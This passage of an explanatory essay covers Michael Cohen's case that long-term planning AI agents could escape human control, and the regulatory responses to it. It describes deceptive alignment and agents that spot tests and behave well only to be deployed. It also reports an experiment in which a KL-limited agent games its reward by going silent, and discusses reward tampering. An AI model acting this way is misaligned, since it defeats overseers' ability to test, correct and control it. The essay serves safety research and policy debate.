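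The paper answers six objections. The hardest to dismiss is deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. Training might produce a network that contains a planner with its own goal. If the planner understood that it was in training, it would imitate people faithfully to avoid being changed, so its training record would look just like an honest imitator's. It would then pursue its own goal once people put the system to use.

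Cohen and Hutter reply first that nothing in the planner's task requires it to believe in a world that continues after the next training update. This reply seems weaker for language models, whose training text includes descriptions of how people train and deploy them. Their second reply doesn't depend on what the planner believes. Some other part of the network has to work out what a human would do, and during training the planner merely approves the result. "A rock could do that," they write. Training should therefore gradually remove the planner or put its parameters to better use. They concede that this is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on how the network is built, and some designs complicate it.

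Developers now go beyond imitation. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement-learning agents built on a purely predictive model. The argument that imitation is safe therefore does not cover the finished system.

### Staying close to human behaviour

Quantilization, a proposal by Jessica Taylor, is a compromise between imitation and maximising reward. The agent imitates a person, but only the best-scoring fraction q of what that person might do. If q is 0.1, it picks from the top tenth. With a smaller q, the agent performs better but behaves less like an ordinary person. If the imitation were perfect, the agent would still never do something no human would do, and Cohen thinks that even with a q of one in a trillion, it would be very useful and unlikely to lead to a takeover.

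Real imitators are uncertain, however. In a slightly unfamiliar situation, a good one might give a probability of one in a million to actions that no human would take, because it can't rule them out. Quantilization can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/q. If q is 0.1, one in a million becomes at most one in 100,000. If q is one in a trillion, the upper limit is

0.000001 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 1,000,000,

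and since no probability exceeds 1, this is no limit at all. The inhuman actions have enough probability to fill the top trillionth a million times over. If they score highest, the agent will always choose one of them, and it is then simply maximising reward.

Language-model developers use a related method. They penalise the trained model for moving away from the original imitator, and they measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

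KL = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / β(a)).

Here π(a) is the probability that the trained model takes action a, and β(a) is the probability that the imitator gives it. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. If the trained model always takes an action to which the imitator gives a probability of one in a million, the KL divergence is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. A limit of 20 nats would allow this.

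Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem persists even with an ideally careful imitator. When something unprecedented happens, the imitator must assign some probability to the hypothesis that people behave normally until this event and then maximise reward, because that hypothesis fits everything observed so far. If the event and the goal are simple to describe, the hypothesis keeps a meaningful probability. A reward-maximising agent can wait for such an event and then behave as the hypothesis predicts, with only a small KL divergence from the imitator.

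More training data barely helps. As the data comes to include some simple events, the next unprecedented one will be more complex, but the researchers prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent built on it played a teacher in a written conversation, while the original model played the student. The agent earned reward when a separate program judged the student's replies positive in tone. The researchers gave the agent a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

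With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. Starting this pattern used much of the budget, but continuing it used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time. Yet a 10-nat budget corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would feature a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the original model's better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

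The experiment showed an agent using a small permitted divergence to behave in a thoroughly unhuman way. Longer conversations did not weaken the effect, so limiting the average divergence per word makes an agent seem safer than it is. A silent teacher is far from a catastrophe, though, and the experiment did not test whether the highest-reward behaviour is generally simple.

The proposed repair is to keep the agent close to a pessimistic imitator, a rule the researchers sum up as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models assigns, and it uses the leftover probability to ask a human for help. Suppose one model gives an attack a probability of one in a million and another gives it zero. The imitator gives it zero and asks for help one time in a million. A finite KL budget then rules out the attack. As long as the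 true model of human behaviour is among the plausible ones, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the real human.

An imitator that asks people for help would also fix the flaw in quantilization, but nobody knows how to compute one efficiently. An ensemble of models might approximate it, though the researchers are reluctant to rely on an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible. People would also have to stay available to answer the imitator's requests, though these become rarer over time.

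### Changing the goal information or the objective

In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent observes people instead of receiving a reward. It assumes that their actions serve some goal, infers the goal and pursues it. Cohen sees the same ambiguity here. In the distal model, people acted to bring about things that are good for them. In the proximal model, they acted so that the machine would record human-like actions, since every action the agent has seen had that effect. An agent that settled on the proximal model would take over the machine to make it keep recording such actions. Cohen allows that this model may seem less plausible to an agent than the proximal model in the magic-box example.

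Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) are more hopeful. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, they argue that changing what the agent maximises can remove the incentive to tamper, however capable the agent becomes. One change is to have the agent judge future outcomes by its present reward function and plan as if that function will always guide it, so that it gains nothing by rewriting the function. Another is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its camera. An agent that knows it has covered the lens then gains nothing by fooling the camera. These results require, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second change also requires a reward function that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. In the magic-box example, somebody would have to find the part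 of the agent's beliefs that represents the number on the box rather than the number in the camera.

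## Cohen's proposals for regulation

Cohen doubts that all developers will choose safer designs, so he wants governments to ban some systems. He made that case to Parliament five months before the interview.

### Evidence to Parliament

On 25 January 2023, Cohen and Osborne were the first witnesses in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into the governance of AI. The official transcript is *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023).

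Cohen told the MPs that superhuman AI could kill everyone, and compared training an AI to training a dog with treats. The dog learns to do whatever earns treats, but if it finds the treat cupboard, it can help itself without doing what its trainer wanted. He then imagined someone using the same method on a bear in the woods, which would probably take the bag of treats by force. The method stops working once the animal is strong enough to take over.

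Tracey Crouch, one of the MPs, took this to mean that nothing could reduce the risk. Cohen disagreed and asked for regulation of "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world". He said some algorithms would have to be regulated away. He would not regulate systems that only make predictions, including those that imitate people, and he thought this would still permit an enormous range of valuable AI.

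Crouch also asked how anyone could regulate AI without an agreed definition of it. Cohen replied that the danger comes from a narrower class of algorithms that is easier to define, so AI was the wrong concept to use. Osborne had earlier recommended judging each application on its merits. That could mean different rules for a planner that runs a warehouse and one that trades shares, whereas Cohen's approach would treat them alike if they worked the same way. Osborne saw no conflict and endorsed everything Cohen had said.

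Cohen wanted regulators to examine the algorithm that produces a model, since the model may be impossible to interpret. He had little faith in testing for catastrophic behaviour, saying that "running it through a bunch of tests is not going to help much." When Katherine Fletcher suggested a rule that would make an AI know it answers to a higher master, he doubted that anyone could write one, and his own proposed rules would apply to developers instead.

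Aaron Bell asked whether global regulation was realistic. Cohen described a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that would actually kill everyone. He said nobwould race to press it if every country understood what it did. Osborne then made the comparison with nuclear weapons. It gave him some hope that countries had controlled the use of these weapons fairly well for decades, even though they offer a strategic advantage. He thought similar frameworks might be possible for advanced AI if people came to see it as comparably dangerous.

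These comparisons lead to different policies. Nobody gains from pressing Cohen's button, so countries that understood it would hardly need inspectors. Nuclear weapons benefit the states that hold them, and those states have limited their use without giving them up. An advanced agent resembles the button only if every government believes that nobody can control such an agent. A government that trusted its own engineers to control one would expect to gain from building it, and Osborne told the same hearing that a massive AI arms race was already under way.

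The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee did not take up Cohen's idea of regulating AI by type of algorithm. Its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), put "the existential challenge" last in its list of twelve. In its final report the following year, announced under the title *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee endorsed the UK's existing sector-by-sector approach, which is closer to Osborne's advice.

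### The ban proposed in *Science*

Cohen developed the idea further with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield. They published their proposal, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), in the journal Science that April. Cohen explained it in a Center for AI Policy podcast episode recorded in September, *Michael K. Cohen on Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024).

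Cohen and his co-authors define a long-term planning agent (LTPA) as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Reinforcement-learning agents with long horizons are the main example. An agent whose goal is specified by something other than reward can also qualify, and may have the same incentive to deceive people and escape their control.

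The definition covers safe systems as well as dangerous ones. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that some LTPAs would, in theory, be "not only benign but magnificent". He wants to ban capable LTPAs because nobody knows how to build one that could thwart human control but would not.

Cohen argues that developers can't find out by testing whether an agent would escape if it could. They would have to give it a real opportunity, and it might succeed. If the opportunity is fake, an agent that recognises the test will behave well so that the developers deploy it. Cohen says that tricking agents may work for years and produce hundreds of papers, but that we would learn nothing from those results about the first agent that sees through the trick.

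A calculation with invented figures shows how much a passed test is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent would seize control if it could, a harmless agent always passes, and a dangerous one recognises the test and passes with probability r. After a pass, the chance that the agent is dangerous is

0.1 × r / (0.1 × r + 0.9).

If r is 0, a pass proves the agent harmless. If r is 0.5, a pass lowers the chance that the agent is dangerous from 10% to about 5%. If r is 1, the chance stays at 10%.

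A test is still informative when an agent fails it. Hacker-Opus attacked outside systems in simulations, and its developers learned a lot from that. Cohen's objection is strongest for an agent that recognises tests and cares about what happens after them.

Cohen and colleagues' core proposal is that "developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs". They would also strictly control the resources needed to build one, and they propose mandatory reporting and production controls to prevent unlawful development. They would count a system as dangerously capable if its developers used enough resources that it might have dangerous capabilities, so a regulator could stop a project before training began. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers could show that such agents were safe.

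In its *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, similarly urged governments to prohibit LTPAs until someone proves them safe. Its definition of LTPAs also mentions opaque goals that a system generates for itself. That part would be harder to enforce, because a regulator can read a training objective in the code but has no reliable way to find a hidden goal.

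### California's SB 1047

The Center for AI Policy interviewed Cohen while California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Cohen said the bill dealt with smaller disasters, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that causes half a billion dollars in damage, and wasn't really about losing control of AI.

He nevertheless defended the bill, arguing that investors publicly dismissed the risk as speculative but would have little to fear from liability unless the models they funded could cause such harm. This argument seems hasty, because a company that considers its models harmless may still object to the cost of complying or of defending itself in court, and Cohen acknowledged that penalties could apply even when no harm occurs.

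Cohen took academics' worries about open models more seriously, since researchers learn a lot from models they can download. But he thought the bill would only discourage developers from releasing models they themselves considered seriously dangerous. He said releasing those for study would be like releasing a pathogen into the wild so that scientists could study it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill later that month.

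### Which systems would the ban cover?

A regulator would first have to decide what counts as long-term planning. For a conventional reinforcement-learning agent, a regulator can tell from the training code how far ahead the algorithm counts rewards. But the definition doesn't say how far ahead an agent must plan to qualify, and a single task can last for days.

Language models are harder to classify. In 2024, Cohen called them reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", because most of their ability came from imitating human text. In 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues wrote that the leading systems were rapidly developing long-term planning. A developer could still argue that its model was designed to finish the current task and that any longer-term planning was accidental. This argument might work, because the definition depends on what an algorithm is designed to do.

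One alternative is to measure the finished system. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, suggest scoring a model on how rigidly it keeps its preferences, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. They would train simple classifiers, called linear probes, to estimate these traits from the model's internal activity, and regulators could then set a legal maximum. They have not yet tested the method, and it relies on looking inside the model, an approach Cohen told MPs was less likely to succeed.

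"Sufficiently capable" is also hard to define. Cohen suggests listing the capabilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimating the resources and training required to produce them. His rough measure is training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. He gives no firm number, saying only that the safe level might be ten to the twenty-something or perhaps ten to the thirty-something. That leaves a lot of uncertainty, since 10^31 is a million times 10^25.

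A standard approximation puts the training compute of a language model at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, applies this to Llama 3.1, an openly available model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

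6 × 405,000,000,000 × 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOPs.

A limit of 10^25 would catch that model, while a limit of 10^31 would allow one trained with more than 200,000 times as much compute.

Osogami mainly objects that training compute misses much of what makes recent agents capable. These agents also reason while they work, and more computation at that stage can improve their planning without further training. Limiting this computation would also be difficult, because several copies can work on a problem in parallel, one run can reuse the results of another, and an agent that keeps learning makes it hard to separate training from use.

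### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Osogami proposes regulating how many consecutive actions an agent may take without a person. In the simplest version, an agent may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very low risk. Developers would tell a regulator which actions the agent can take, how many it may take before a person steps in, and what evidence they have that shorter sequences are safe. The count could leave out internal reasoning and cover only actions that affect the outside world, such as sending a command to other software.

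This has a clear advantage over the ban proposed in Science because it applies however the developers built the agent, so a regulator doesn't have to decide whether they designed it to plan. Osogami agrees with Cohen and colleagues that nobody should develop long-term planning agents (LTPAs), and he would keep training compute as one part of a broader system.

But the evidence for each increase in T comes from watching agents behave well, which is the kind of evidence Cohen distrusts. An agent that waits until its 1,000th action to do harm will have a perfect record after 999. Osogami himself warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a chosen date.

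Actions are also hard to count, because a single command can start a program that does thousands of things. If a person's approval resets the count, an agent can pursue one plan through many short sequences, and the limit then depends on how closely that person checks what they approve. Osborne had warned MPs about people who would evade AI rules by adding a "human dummy" to approve whatever the machine decides. Osogami accepts that his proposal doesn't solve the whole problem. He has no answer yet for agents that happen to work together without central control, and he lists as an open question how to make an agent stop at its limit.

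### Enforcement abroad and the cost of a ban

Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that the United States could sign treaties with other countries and verify that they comply, or restrict their access to the hardware needed to build LTPAs. He suggested export controls as an interim step against countries where diplomacy seems unlikely to work. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* outlines an international body that would set minimum safety measures, with access to markets depending on compliance.

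Regulation is easier to enforce if dangerous agents require huge and conspicuous amounts of hardware. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less hardware, so regulators have to lower the legal limit and inspectors have to watch more sites. Inspectors would also have to learn what a data centre is computing, because the same chips can train either a permitted imitator or a forbidden planner.

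Cohen concedes that the ban would stop some harmless systems. He isn't optimistic about defining the dangerous ones precisely, and he thinks it's too risky to wait for a precise definition. Pure imitators would be exempt however capable they became, and so would agents with short horizons. An agent that could manage a long research programme better than any person might be forbidden, even if it would never harm anyone.

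Cohen assured MPs that plenty of valuable AI would remain under the ban. He was relying largely on AI that imitates people, and he expected good imitations to do much of the economy's work cheaply. Developers have since added more and more reinforcement learning to these systems, presumably because it makes them more useful. The ban would therefore take away more of AI's benefits than his testimony suggested.

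### The case for evaluation

Many researchers would let developers build first and stop if tests reveal a problem. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that all leading developers halt certain work whenever one of them finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and resume only after analysing the danger and taking precautions. This approach avoids banning harmless systems in advance, but it fails if the first agent able to escape also hides that ability, which is the case Cohen worries about.

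*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a 2025 article in *Science*, lists loss of control among the risks for which there is only partial evidence, and suggests that governments respond to expert disagreement by helping to produce more evidence. Cohen agrees that research could narrow the ban, but he thinks much of the academic disagreement comes from people who dismiss the argument as speculation without saying which step is wrong.

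Cohen's own proposal also requires evaluation. To estimate what resources would produce a dangerous agent, regulators need to know what existing agents can do and how quickly they are improving. Tests of weaker systems can provide this information, even if no test could show that a much stronger system is safe.

### The law and outside evaluators in late 2026

No jurisdiction appears to restrict AI systems by how far ahead they plan. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to Cohen's use of compute. As Osogami explains, it presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. The provider must then meet extra obligations, such as supplying technical documentation, but may still build the model. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, also focused on training compute. In 2025, California passed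 a narrower successor to SB 1047 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Outside evaluation has advanced mainly through voluntary promises. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, access like its own employees have. It also noted that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. METR's team of six uses Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require some redactions.

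OpenAI followed in November, giving narrower access to four outside groups, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the voluntary arrangement but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

One of the four groups, Apollo Research, shares part of Cohen's diagnosis. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough, partly because models may recognise the test and partly because a model can do harm inside the company long before release. Apollo proposes that evaluators work inside the company and watch development. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months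 at OpenAI studying, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Studying incentives during training is close to what Cohen recommends, and it doesn't depend entirely on fooling the model. In earlier work, Apollo and OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning proceeds. If Cohen's argument is right, this is the sort of early sign to look for.

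The evaluators have much less power than the regulator Cohen wants. They can investigate and publish, but these arrangements don't let them forbid a training run. The public also sees only part of what they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators wrote that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.
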